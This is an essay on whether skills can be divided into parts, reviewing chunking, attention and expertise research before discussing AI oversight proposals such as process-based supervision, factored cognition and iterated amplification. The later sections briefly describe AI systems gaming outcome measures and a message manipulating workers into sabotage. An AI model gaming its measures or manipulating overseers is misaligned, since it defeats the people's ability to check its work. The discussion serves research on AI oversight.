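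Popp and colleagues found no detectable difference in overall speed between the eight and the others. The group was so small that they could easily have missed one, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people should learn such sequences whole. It provides better evidence about where to divide them. A teacher who puts the boundaries in the wrong places can slow a learner down for a week or two and leave small effects that last longer.

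### Chunks in the brain

If pauses mark the boundaries between chunks, brain activity should differ at those moments. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences*, a review of research on automatic movement, describes two experiments on the presupplementary motor area, a region that helps to start movements. When monkeys were learning to press buttons in order, neurons there fired before every press. As the monkeys improved, most of the neurons fired mainly at the start of a chunk, and the chunks grew until the monkeys performed the whole sequence as a single chunk.

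In the other experiment, people thoroughly practised a sequence of 12 finger movements, and researchers then briefly disturbed the same region with magnetic pulses through the skull. The pulses affected performance when delivered between two chunks but not during one. This is stronger evidence than pauses alone because the researchers intervened at the boundaries instead of only observing them.

Brain scans suggest that people store chunks and whole sequences in overlapping brain areas. In *Neural Organization of Hierarchical Motor Sequence Representations in the Human Neocortex*, Yokoi and Diedrichsen (2019) scanned people performing eight practised sequences of presses and compared the fine patterns of activity. If an area stores chunks, its activity should be similar for two sequences that share a chunk. They found evidence of single presses in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands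 towards the muscles. Evidence of chunks and whole sequences overlapped in the premotor and parietal areas, which help to plan movements. Yokoi told BrainsCAN, a neuroscience programme at Western University in Canada, that the brain represents sequences in "partly hierarchical, yet partly flat ways".

Researchers disagree about whether M1 deals only with single movements. Kornysheva and Diedrichsen (2014), in *Human premotor areas parse sequences into their spatial and temporal features*, found that M1 combined the order and rhythm of a finger sequence into one pattern, while the premotor areas kept them separate. Ohbayashi and Picard (2026), in *Gradual consolidation of skilled sequential movements in primary motor cortex*, blocked protein production in the M1 of monkeys, which interferes with memory storage. The monkeys could still make the movements, but they got worse at sequences they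 had to remember. The effect was smaller after more practice. This would be hard to explain if M1 stored nothing about sequences, so the scans may have missed sequence information there.

As people learn a sequence, the brain may also come to represent the same key press differently depending on its place in the sequence. Dash, Iwane and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence action representations contextualize during early skill learning*, had people type 4-1-3-2-4 repeatedly with the left hand, so that the index finger made both the first press and the last. They recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. As people learned, the activity for the two index-finger presses became more different, mostly during the ten-second rests between bouts of typing, and this change correlated with improvement in the skill.

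The presses still had much in common. Dash and colleagues trained a computer program on the first day's recordings to identify which finger was pressing. On the second day, it was right 87% of the time for the practised sequence and 79% for sequences the participants had never practised. Guessing among four fingers would be right about 25% of the time.

### From key presses to tennis strokes

The holistic-learning objection is most plausible for movements like a tennis serve, which is not much like pressing keys. Wong and Krakauer (2019), in *Why Are Sequence Representations in M1 So Elusive?*, point out that participants in key-pressing experiments already know how to press keys, so they mainly learn the order. Someone learning a backhand has to learn the movement itself, and it is hard to say where one component ends and the next begins. Wong and Krakauer guess that the brain stores a stroke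 differently from a series of presses. Nobody has shown this, but if they are right, the key-pressing experiments may apply better to entering a PIN than to a serve.

Smooth movements without pauses can still have parts. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2026), in *Behavioral evidence for the hierarchical execution of sequential movements*, had 20 people move a fingertip quickly through a series of circles on a table and back to the start. The circles were 7 to 11 cm wide, so people could cut corners, and their path to one circle depended on where they were going next. The researchers compared these paths with two computer models, one that planned the entire path before moving and another that planned the first part and added the rest as the hand moved.

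Many of the paths had shapes that the whole-path model could not produce. They fitted the other model, in which the first two targets form one movement and the third is joined on. Most participants seemed to plan some sequences whole and others in parts. But they did only 20 successful repetitions of each sequence, so the experiment tested how people plan a fairly new movement. With years of practice, they might have planned every sequence whole.

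Some evidence from computer simulations points the other way. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) trained artificial neural networks to make reaching movements and compared them with recorded brain activity. For movements with two reaches in a row, a network that had first learned single reaches resembled the brain less than one that had learned double reaches from scratch. One interpretation is that the brain prepares the two reaches as a single plan. This evidence is indirect, because a network can resemble the brain poorly for reasons unrelated to how people combine movements.

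### Reusing part of a skill

A chunk is usable separately if people can move it elsewhere and keep some of the benefit of practice. Wong and Krakauer note that people who have learned a sequence do better when its chunks come in a new order than when the whole sequence is new. A skill's parts can also be features that occur together, such as order and rhythm. Participants in Kornysheva and Diedrichsen's study could carry over a practised order of presses to a new rhythm, and a practised rhythm to a new order.

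Reusing very small parts of a skill may not help. In *Repetition effects reveal the sub-sequence representation of actions*, Shahbazi, Pruszynski and Diedrichsen (2024) gave 30 people random sequences of 11 presses. Some sequences repeated all or part of the previous one. People performed a fully repeated sequence 125 milliseconds faster than a new one. They were 51 milliseconds faster when six presses in a row were repeated, whether at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Repeating six presses in scattered places, singly or in pairs, made no reliable difference.

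This fits Holding's advice to divide tasks into "small wholes". However, the participants had performed each sequence only moments before, so the result applies to memories that have just begun to form. It could be different for a skill that someone has practised for years.

Practice may make the parts of a skill less reusable. Taatgen, in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, describes research by Rickard and colleagues suggesting that people who know that 3 + 5 = 8 remember 5 + 3 separately rather than working it out from that fact. He also cites an experiment by Anderson and Fincham on reasoning by analogy, in which practice on one type of problem helped less and less with other types. An expert's skill could therefore have parts closely tied to the task in which the expert learned them. A coach could still correct one of those parts, but it might be of little use in a different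 skill.

### Small units or whole situations?

Key presses take a fraction of a second, while becoming good at algebra or chess takes hundreds of hours. Anderson (2002), in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude*, argues that learning over 100 hours consists of many brief episodes, each involving a small unit of knowledge. He calls this the Decomposition Thesis. The alternative, which the psychologist Robert Siegler called the theory of the "immaculate transition", is that people advance through sudden reorganisations of what they know, such as moments of insight.

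Anderson's main evidence comes from computer tutors that he and his colleagues built for mathematics and programming. A typical course contained about 500 rules, each covering roughly ten seconds of work. One geometry rule was that to prove two triangles congruent, the student should try to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent. The tutor compared each step a student took with the rules and estimated which rules the student knew.

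Anderson and his colleagues could predict how well students would do on a complex problem, such as writing a short program, from their progress on the individual rules. Knowing which rules a student had learned should not have helped much if a skill like algebra were indivisible. Students also learned better when the tutor gave them problems that used their weak rules than when they had more general practice. These results are good evidence that people build these skills from parts and that teachers can work on the parts separately.

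School algebra is a favourable case for the thesis. Anderson notes that the steps in such tasks are nearly independent, which makes them more like the dials on Simon's defective safe than the toss and swing of a serve. The students were also still learning, so the tutors could have tracked the rules accurately even if those rules later merged into a skill that an expert could not separate into parts.

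Taatgen proposes much smaller units than Anderson's rules. In his theory, each basic element of a skill moves or compares one piece of information in the mind, whatever that information is about. He likens the elements to machine code, the simple instructions that make up every computer program. With practice, people combine the elements into larger units, and they can use some of those units in other tasks.

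Taatgen applied the theory to an experiment by Singley and Anderson, published in 1985, in which people learned one text editor and then switched to another. Some were line editors and one was a screen editor. Practice on one kind gave people 62% transfer to the other, but counting the rules the editors shared predicted only 33%. Taatgen's model came closer because editors with different rules can still share smaller elements.

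A better fit does not prove that the elements exist. Taatgen also wanted to explain transfer between tasks that look nothing alike, but the evidence for such transfer is mixed. In one well-known study, memory training improved scores on a reasoning test, but several attempts to repeat the result failed. Even if the theory is right, a coach may not be able to use it, because nobody can drill an element that consists of mentally comparing two pieces of information.

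*Mind over Machine* (1986), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, makes the best-known case that expertise works as a whole rather than as a set of parts. It describes five stages of skill. A novice driver follows fixed rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also notices things that are hard to put into a rule, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and plans how to reach it. A proficient driver immediately sees what matters in a situation but still has to decide what to do. An expert usually sees what to do immediately as well.

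The Dreyfuses accept that adults often build skills from parts, since their novices start with rules, but they deny that the finished skill is made of those parts. In their view, an expert recognises a situation as similar to earlier ones without breaking it down into features. They based the stages largely on how pilots, drivers, chess players and language learners described their progress, and people may not notice chunks in their own performance. The participants in Popp and colleagues' experiment kept the same boundaries between chunks long after the researchers had stopped cueing them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the parts disappear with practice, at least over three weeks and in a simple skill.

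Like the Dreyfuses, Chase and Simon thought that a chess master recognises good moves quickly and unconsciously, and they wrote that masters were not mistaken to say they "see" the right move. But they disagree with the Dreyfuses about whether what the master recognises has components. Gong and colleagues describe a later exchange in this argument. Linhares and Brum found that stronger players were better at matching positions by abstract relations, even when the pieces stood on different squares. Bilalić and Gobet replied that the players had done this only because the instructions asked them to.

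Experiments on remembering chess positions can't settle whether a practised skill still has parts, because remembering a position is not the same as choosing a good move. A master might store the board in chunks and still judge it as a whole. A skill may also have parts that people do better not to think about while performing it.

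## Does attending to the steps make experts worse?

Most psychologists who study skill think that practice changes how people control a movement. A beginner keeps separate rules in working memory, which can hold only a little information at once, and attends to them one after another. After enough practice, procedures that run largely without attention take over. An expert who attends to the steps again may therefore lose some of the benefit of practice.

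There is good evidence that skilled people need to pay less attention to what they are doing. *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues) describes a 1972 experiment in which skilled pianists sight-read music about as well while repeating words they heard as when they only played. In a 1979 experiment, experienced ice hockey players could take a puck round a slalom course while naming shapes on a screen, but novices got much worse at it. The hockey result is harder to interpret, because novices need to look at the puck and can't also watch a screen. Later experiments avoided this problem by having golfers listen for a word while they putted. Experienced golfers putted as well as before, but novices putted worse.

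But someone who can perform a skill without attending to it might perform just as well while attending to it. The holistic-learning objection depends on the stronger claim that attending to the parts makes performance worse.

### Bringing the rules back

In *Implicit knowledge, stress and skill failure*, Masters (1992) studied why people fail at well-practised skills under stress. His theory, which he called reinvestment, is that they go back to using the rules they know about the movement to control it deliberately. As Beilock and colleagues explain it, the practised routine then breaks down into smaller independent units, much as it was early in learning. The performer has to start each unit separately, which takes time and brings back the chance of an error at every transition. For example, a tennis player serving for the match who thinks about the toss, then the knees, then the racket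 would be splitting the serve back into three separate movements.

If this is right, people who never learned any rules should have nothing to reinvest. Masters had some people learn golf putting explicitly and others implicitly, so that the second group gained little knowledge they could put into words. Stress harmed only the explicit learners' putting. But Mullen, Hardy and Jones, in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress*, pointed out that Masters had given the implicit learners a speaking task during practice, to stop them talking themselves through the putt, and dropped it for the stress test. They may have avoided the decline only because their task had become easier. Two attempts to replicate the experiment gave contradictory results, according to Oldham (2001).

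Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr developed a similar theory called explicit monitoring. As DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) summarise it, pressure makes people self-conscious about performing correctly, so they watch what they are doing, which disrupts procedures that normally run outside awareness. The main alternative explanation is that pressure distracts people and leaves them too little attention for the task.

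Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes an experiment in which Beilock and Carr tested these explanations by giving golf lessons to 54 people. One group trained normally, one trained while listening for a spoken word, and one trained in front of a video camera that kept them aware of themselves. When Beilock later tested them, only the camera group putted as well as they had before. If distraction were the problem, training with distractions should have helped. However, the camera may have helped by getting people used to being judged, whether or not it made them attend to their movements. DeCaro and colleagues note that the evidence for explicit monitoring comes mainly from automatic skills such as putting, so that explanation may not apply to work that people have to think through.

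### Putting and dribbling

Beilock and colleagues then tested the effect of attention without adding pressure. They recruited 21 students who had played at least two years of high-school team golf or had a handicap below eight. The students tried to putt the ball so that it stopped on a square of tape 1.2 to 1.5 metres away. After 20 practice putts, they took 20 putts while monitoring their swing, saying "stop" the moment the club finished its follow-through. They took another 20 while listening to tones and saying "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. Half the students did these two tasks in the reverse order.

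The ball stopped an average of 15.1 cm from the target in practice, 13.7 cm with the tones and 19.4 cm when the golfers monitored their swing. The slight improvement with the tones could easily be due to chance. The drop in accuracy from monitoring was large and statistically reliable.

The second experiment compared ten soccer players, who had an average of 13 years' competitive experience, with ten novices. All were right-footed. They dribbled a ball around six cones as fast as they could, using only the right foot or only the left. In one condition, they had to attend to the foot and say, whenever a tone sounded, whether the inside or the outside had just touched the ball. In the other, they listened to a list of words and repeated "thorn" whenever they heard it.

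| Average time in seconds | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Novices, left foot | 9.3 | 10.5 |
| Experienced players, right foot | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Experienced players, left foot | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The experienced players were almost two seconds slower when they attended to their right foot, and they lost most of their lead over the novices. Yet they were faster when they attended to their left foot, which they used less well. If experienced players were just worse at following odd instructions, they would have slowed down with both feet. The effect of attention seems to depend on how automatic the movement is, which suggests that an expert who is rebuilding a weak part of a skill may benefit from thinking about it.

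With ten people in each group and two runs per condition, the times are not very precise, and the novices' differences were only a tendency. But Beilock and Gray (2012), in *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, found the same pattern in expert golfers, who putted least accurately when a task drew their attention to the swing.

These experiments give less support to Masters's explanation of the harm. Beilock and colleagues measured where the ball stopped and how long the dribbling took, so they could not tell whether the movement had broken into separate units. The golfers also had to monitor the end of their follow-through, which is a peculiar thing to attend to because the ball has already gone. They may have putted worse because it was the wrong thing to think about, and they might have putted as well as usual if they had chosen what to attend to.

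### Describing a skill afterwards

Coaches have to put their skills into words, usually when they aren't performing them. Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, tested whether doing so could also harm performance. Eighty golfers practised a putt until they got it on target three times in a row. Half then spent five minutes writing down everything they could remember about how they had done it, while the other half rated words unrelated to golf. Finally, everyone putted until they again succeeded three times in a row.

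Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described the putt needed twice as many attempts as those who had not. Five minutes of writing about it brought them down to the level of the less skilled golfers, for whom describing the putt had no measurable effect, though it may have helped slightly. None of the groups were experts, though. *Novice motor performance* (Chauvel, Maquestiaux and colleagues, 2012) gives the average self-reported score for nine holes as 42.5 strokes for the more skilled golfers and 54.6 for the less skilled.

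Flegal and Anderson offer several explanations. Recalling facts may temporarily interfere with the memory system that controls movement. Describing the putt may split the routine into its components, as Masters proposed. Or golfers may still be thinking about what they described when they next putt, which would make this the same effect that Beilock and colleagues found. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

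Chauvel and colleagues tried a similar procedure with 80 people who had never played golf. Half learned close to the hole, where they made 87% of their putts. The other half learned from further away, where they made only 50% and so had more reason to try out rules about how to putt. When this second group moved to an easier distance, those who had not described their putting holed 5.5 more putts out of 40, while those who had described it did not reliably improve. Describing the putt had no clear effect on the people who had learned close to the hole. These results conflict with Flegal and Anderson's account, on which describing the putt should do little harm to beginners, least of all to those who rely on rules. Putting a skill into words may therefore cause trouble for reasons other than the loss of an expert's automatic control.

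The idea that words can damage a memory comes from research on faces. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and later asked some of them to describe the robber. Of those who described him, 38% then picked him out of a line-up, compared with 64% of those who had done an unrelated task. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. One explanation is that people normally recognise a face as a whole, but describing it makes them focus on separate features, such as the nose. This is close to the holistic-learning objection, and a similar question arises about language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

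In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on a large scale, following a plan they had published in advance. *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 31 laboratories took part in the first round and 22 in the second. In the first round, people who described the robber were only four percentage points less likely to identify him. But Schooler (2014) explains in *Turning the Lens* that the plan contained a mistake he had missed when he checked it. People described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, whereas in the original experiment the 20-minute wait came before the description. With the original timing, the difference was 16 points.

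So the effect is real, but it is smaller than it first seemed and depends on timing. It may also reflect reluctance to choose rather than a failure of memory. Describing the robber made people more likely to miss him, but not more likely to pick the wrong man. In *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022) tested 2,000 people, half of them with line-ups that did not include the culprit. People who had described him made fewer correct identifications because they were more reluctant to choose anyone, but they were no worse at telling guilty from innocent. An earlier study by Wilson and colleagues found that describing the culprit did make people worse at this. If Holdstock and colleagues are right, we can infer little about putting from the face experiments, because putting has no obvious equivalent of reluctance to choose.

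In *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise*, Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean (2014) showed 92 people short videos of fencing and asked them to pick out each sequence from similar ones. Describing the movements before choosing raised novices' accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowered that of recreational fencers from 93% to 81%. Experts, who included instructors and top-level fencers, scored 97% without describing the movements and 96% after describing them. Those scores are nearly perfect, so a harder test might have revealed some harm, but the result still counts against the idea that harm increases with skill. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues think describing the movements hurts recreational fencers because they can see more than they can put into words, whereas experts also have the words. The experiment tested recognition of fencing movements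 and did not measure how well people fenced.

### Thinking about the body

Much more research compares an internal focus of attention with an external one. People with an internal focus concentrate on their own body, such as their arms during a golf swing, while people with an external focus concentrate on the effect they want, such as the motion of the club. In the founding experiment, published in 1998, people learned to use a ski simulator better when they thought about its wheels than when they thought about their feet, which were directly above the wheels.

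*Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 73 studies of immediate performance, with 1,824 participants, and 40 studies of learning, with 1,274. External focus produced better results on every measure, for both novices and experts. Coaches in golf, tennis and baseball already recommended it.

McKay, Corson and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Reporting bias, not external Focus*. If researchers published every study, the results of small studies would scatter evenly on both sides of the true effect. If most published small studies show large benefits, less favourable results probably went unpublished. Nobody knows exactly which results are missing, so McKay and colleagues combined 36 statistical models with different assumptions, giving the most weight to the models that fitted the data best.

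| Advantage of external focus (Hedges' g) | Chua and colleagues | McKay and colleagues | 95% credible interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate performance | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Later test of the same task | 0.58 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.74 |
| Later test of a variation on the task | 0.58 | 0.09 | −0.21 to 0.62 |

Chua and colleagues anticipated this criticism. They averaged only the studies with non-significant results, still found an advantage, and concluded that no amount of reporting bias could explain it. McKay and colleagues reply that this check works only if all non-significant results are equally likely to go unpublished. If results that nearly reached significance were published more often than results that favoured internal focus, the average would still be too high.

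The reanalysis is more convincing about immediate performance than about learning. For learning, the data favoured no effect over some effect by only 1.3 to one, and the intervals are wide enough to include a useful benefit. McKay and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overcorrected. Results also varied widely between studies, so an internal focus may be better in some situations. Coaches currently have no strong reason to forbid players from thinking about their bodies.

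The reanalysis doesn't overturn the findings of Beilock and colleagues, whose experiments Chua and colleagues deliberately left out. Attending to the skill meant attending to the foot, an internal focus, in the soccer experiment, but to the motion of the bat, an external focus, in a similar baseball experiment. Still, the reanalysis is a reason for caution about any small experiment on attention in sport, including those with 20 golfers or soccer players.

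Focusing on the body is also different from dividing a task. A tennis player who thinks about her elbow throughout a serve still performs the serve as a single movement. Someone who writes a report chapter by chapter has divided the task, but can be absorbed in each chapter. So even if thinking about the body always made people worse, that wouldn't be a reason to stop dividing work.

### Do experts think while they perform?

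At the last of Hubert Dreyfus's stages of skill, people act without deliberating or monitoring what they do, which he called absorbed coping. He discussed Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who could no longer make routine throws to first base but still threw well when he had no time to think. Dreyfus took this to show that reflection destroys expert performance, but Knoblauch may have started to think about his throws because they had begun to go wrong.

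In *Does bodily awareness interfere with highly skilled movement?*, Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues that attention to movement typically does not harm expert athletes and performing artists, who are trying to excel and not just to get by. She accepts that it may interfere with routine skills such as climbing stairs. The philosophers Wayne Christensen and John Sutton and the psychologist Doris McIlwain take a position between Montero's and the view that attention harms experts. They think automatic processes handle most of the detail of a movement while the expert thinks about strategy and whatever is difficult or unusual in the situation.

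Fridland goes further in *Skill learning and conceptual thought* and makes attention part of the definition of skill. She defines a skill as an ability that someone has refined through effortful attention to the ability itself, and not only to its goal. For example, a pianist who can already play a piece keeps working on how she plays it. Fridland proposes that this work also frees the elements of an action from the setting in which a person learned them, so that they can be used in others. If so, attention helps give a skill its reusable parts. Her proposal is philosophical, and she does not test it with an experiment.

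The theories make different predictions about experts' thinking. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson explain in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting* that thinking should decline with skill if expertise is mainly automatic, and increase if experts rely on more conscious control. One way to test this is to have golfers say their thoughts aloud as they play. In *Evidence for Skill Level Differences in the Thought Processes of Golfers*, a 2016 study, highly skilled golfers mentioned planning on 76% of putts in a practice round, and moderately skilled golfers on 40%. They also evaluated more of their putts, 88% compared with 56%. In competition, planning was again more common among the highly skilled.

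*Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, a 2015 study, found no significant loss of performance among golfers who said their thoughts aloud, even when they also had to explain them. Skilled golfers said little about technique and mostly talked about planning a shot or judging how it had gone.

This fits the intermediate position best, and it doesn't conflict with the putting experiment. Golfers can study the slope, choose a line and decide how hard to hit the ball, then make the stroke without supervising it. Beilock and colleagues interfered with the stroke, which takes a second or two, but not with the planning. So dividing a stroke while making it may be a bad idea, but experts seem to routinely separate planning, doing and evaluating.

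### What experts leave out

The person who lists the steps of a skilled job is usually an expert or has interviewed one. If experts no longer attend to many of those steps, as the golfers' silence about technique suggests, they may leave them out.

Researchers use cognitive task analysis, a set of structured interview methods, to recover the steps that experts leave out when they teach. For a 2014 study in *Academic Medicine*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening an airway through the neck, then compared what the surgeons said with a full list of steps compiled from interviews. On average, the surgeons left out about half of the actions and nearly three-quarters of the decisions. When an interviewer asked them structured questions, the share of steps they described rose from less than half to about two-thirds.

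Three surgeons and one procedure can't give a reliable figure for experts in general. But even though the surgeons were trying to teach, they omitted more of the decisions than of the actions. A trainee can see a surgeon make a cut but can't see why the surgeon chose that spot. Someone who divided the procedure using only one surgeon's account would probably produce steps that looked complete but lacked many of the judgements that connect them. If the divided version then went badly, people could easily conclude that the skill was indivisible, when the list was just incomplete. Interviewing several experts and comparing their answers would reduce this risk, since they may not all forget the same things.

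## Can a skill its owner cannot explain be divided among workers?

The surgeons who left steps out of their teaching could describe more of those steps when an interviewer asked structured questions. But some knowledge may be impossible to draw out with questions. For example, a person who has read thousands of English sentences alongside their French translations may translate well without being able to explain how, and so could not write instructions for dividing the work among a team.

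AI researchers have argued about this example because some of them hope to supervise AI systems through factored cognition, which gives small parts of a task to "individual agents who don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018). A skill that works only on whole sentences is a hard test of that plan.

### Judging the process or the result

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) calls supervising an AI system by its final results outcome-based, and supervising it by its steps process-based. Engineers relied on process when they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work. They had never watched a similar telescope unfold in space, but they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

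Some results, such as a vaccine's effects decades later, arrive too late to learn from. A system trained on results may also learn to make the measure look good instead of doing the job. In Ought's example, a review of research on iron supplements, a reader who doesn't know whether iron helps can still check whether the system searched for the right studies, picked out the randomised trials and excluded the biased ones.

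Ought admits that process-based supervision may reduce performance somewhat. In end-to-end training, developers train one system from input to final output without prescribing intermediate steps. Ought thinks this could almost always improve a system's score on any single measure, but the components would soon stop making sense on their own. End-to-end systems have already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language. So the main argument for process-based supervision is that its steps can be checked.

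But a small step is not always easy to check. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. An auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell whether the question matters. Byrnes expects thorough audits to become almost as much work as redoing the project. He is criticising a version of process-based supervision in which the AI may think unseen for hours before it proposes a step. Smaller steps would expose more of that thinking, but the auditor still wouldn't know the project's history.

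### Learning from a team of copies

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train an AI model by repeatedly combining answers to easier subquestions and having the model learn from the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with a person and an untrained model. The person splits each question into subquestions, sends them to copies of the model, and combines the answers. At first the copies return nonsense, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to imitate those answers. The copies can then answer easy subquestions, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns from those answers in turn. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

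Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial problems, with a simple program in place of the person. One problem used a rule σ that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64, and the model had to work out where a number *x* ends up after many applications of the rule. To apply it seven times, the program asks where *x* lands after three applications, asks where that result lands after another three, and then applies the rule once more:

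σ⁷(*x*) = σ(σ³(σ³(*x*)))

The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, the researchers chose problems that they already knew how to divide exactly, and they say the results do not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

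Christiano and colleagues also concede part of the holistic-learning objection, writing that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. The trained model may therefore learn its own holistic method instead of following the division. This would help performance but weaken the argument about checking, because people would have checked the steps that produced the training examples, and the finished model might not take those steps.

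### One sentence, many workers

Paul Christiano credits the translation example to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. In Christiano's account, a person studies many phrases and their translations and learns to predict one from the other. The knowledge is somewhere in the person's brain, but they may be able to use it only on the kind of input they learned it from, which a worker who sees only two words of a sentence doesn't have.

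Christiano resists the obvious solution of showing one worker the whole sentence, because a long enough message could include an argument so clever that it persuades a worker to sabotage the project. Adding more copies of that worker wouldn't help, since they would all fall for it. He hopes to prevent this by breaking every message into pieces too simple to manipulate anyone. This includes harmless messages, such as a sentence about schoolchildren, because he wants a procedure that is safe for any message.

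Christiano's plan for translation is to go from the text to its meaning, then from the meaning to text in the other language. A questioner asked him to show how this would work on a sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and ends "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". He sketched the first half, from text to meaning.

| Worker | What the worker sees | What the worker does |
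|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A reference to a list of 20 words, but not the words | Goes through the 19 places to cut the list in two and asks what each half could mean |
| Worker on the first half | A reference to the eight words up to "class" | Reports that they refer to certain people and imply certain facts |
| Worker on the second half | A reference to the other 12 words | Reports that they attribute something to whoever the sentence is about |
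| Combiner | References to the two reports | Reports that the facts hold and that those people have that attribute |
| Judge | A reference to the combined meaning | Estimates how likely it is that someone would want to say this, and in these words |

The workers given the two halves would divide them again in the same way. After enough divisions, one worker might only have to decide whether "sit still" is an idiom, and no one would read the whole sentence.

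Christiano did not finish the example, because the number of questions grows exponentially. There are about 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting a 20-word sentence in two until only single words remain. But the sentence contains only 210 unbroken stretches of words, so workers who could reuse one another's answers would have much less to do.

The questioner picked the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. It might mean that a particular group of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, or that undisciplined children in the class tended to be like that. The questioner noticed the second meaning just by reading the sentence, but Christiano thought the workers would have to go much deeper to find it, perhaps by searching a very large database for similar uses of the words.

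### What happens to the translator's skill

Christiano accepts that the group loses the skill. He expects translations to get worse as the pieces get smaller, until perhaps nobody in the group knows any French and the group can only suggest consulting a dictionary. He proposes that the group relearn the skill from data. It would receive pairs of sentences and translations, as the original translator did, and work out how to learn from them. Christiano leaves open whether enough workers with very limited abilities can together become arbitrarily capable, as this proposal requires, or get stuck at some level.

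If the answer is favourable, a group could become good at translation without access to the translator's knowledge. But Christiano would then have replaced the translator's skill rather than divided it, so Wei Dai's objection still holds on the narrower question of whether this particular skill can be reproduced from its parts.

Relearning the skill may also be harder than learning it the first time. A group that translates by way of meanings needs to know a lot of linguistics. When Christiano and his questioner discussed this, machine-learning systems could already learn to translate from examples, but nobody had built one that could learn linguistics and use it to work out how to translate. A developer who insisted on this indirect method might fall behind one who trained a system directly. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification.

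The five artificial problems suggest that teaching a model to divide a question can sometimes take far fewer examples than teaching it to answer one directly. But someone first had to know how to divide those problems, and nobody has an equally exact method for French. The linguistics is less of an obstacle now that language models can discuss grammar as well as translate, but applying it may not improve their translations. Researchers have tested whether it does by telling models to translate in steps.

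Another objection is that mistakes are hard to trace and correct. When an ordinary neural network makes an error in training, a program works backwards from the error and slightly adjusts the whole network to reduce it. A tree of written questions and answers has no such mechanism. If a customer sends back a translation because the group chose the wrong one of two possible meanings, the fault could be anywhere in the two large branches where workers weighed those meanings. The cause might even be a mistaken theory in linguistics that all the workers had learned.

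One participant in the discussion suggested tracing errors by starting from the correct translation, asking how the answer to each subquestion would have to change to produce it, and then doing the same one level down. This requires only one visit to each question, so it should take roughly as long as the original translation. However, several different changes might each repair the result, and a worker may have combined good answers badly. A programmer debugging translation software can see that an intermediate result makes no sense in French, but that takes a feel for the language, which the group has given up.

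### Knowledge that is hard to hand over

Some critics doubt that the method can work for science or engineering, where a person holds many related ideas in mind. One imagined a project in which each scientist has a week but needs the whole week to absorb what others have done, so each hands the project on without adding anything. In an experiment that gave each participant ten minutes, people spent some of the later rounds tidying notes and working out what to do next.

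Christiano answers that a group can spread a complicated idea among its members. One worker could track one condition that a theory has to meet, and another could track a second. A third could then reason about whatever meets both without knowing the details of either. He argues that people can distribute anything they can formalise, such as calculus, and that intuition only lets them reach the same conclusions faster. For flashes of insight, the group could generate a great many candidate ideas and check each one.

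This argument is persuasive about finished knowledge such as calculus, which textbooks already teach to people who could not have invented it. It is less persuasive about a scientist halfway through a project, who may have strong views about what to try next that nobody has yet stated formally. Generating ideas and checking them also helps only if the group can divide the checking safely. The amount of work the group must do matters less than it might seem, because that work trains a model that then answers quickly by itself.

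Another critic compared factored cognition with a meeting. Someone may sit silently in a meeting for an hour, then speak up because a colleague has proposed something she tried last week without success. A worker in factored cognition presents a report and leaves before the colleague speaks. A coordinator can put another question to the part of the group that dealt with last week's attempt, but only after suspecting there is something to ask. The person in the meeting was useful because nobody else knew what she knew. None of Christiano's replies fully deals with this objection.

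### Arguments, novels and quiz questions

Ought tested factored cognition on people. *What we do and why* (2019) describes Ought's move from having participants break down tasks to having them break down the evaluation of someone else's work. Ought (2020) then tested short arguments for claims about film reviews, showing each participant one step of an argument but not the review or the other steps. Without an argument, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judging single steps allowed the group to detect some invalid arguments, because some steps supporting false claims were implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

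Wei Dai, commenting on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, thought the results were not very conclusive and could find no later ones. The results are weak evidence for either side, because a film review is very different from a problem that people can't judge as a whole.

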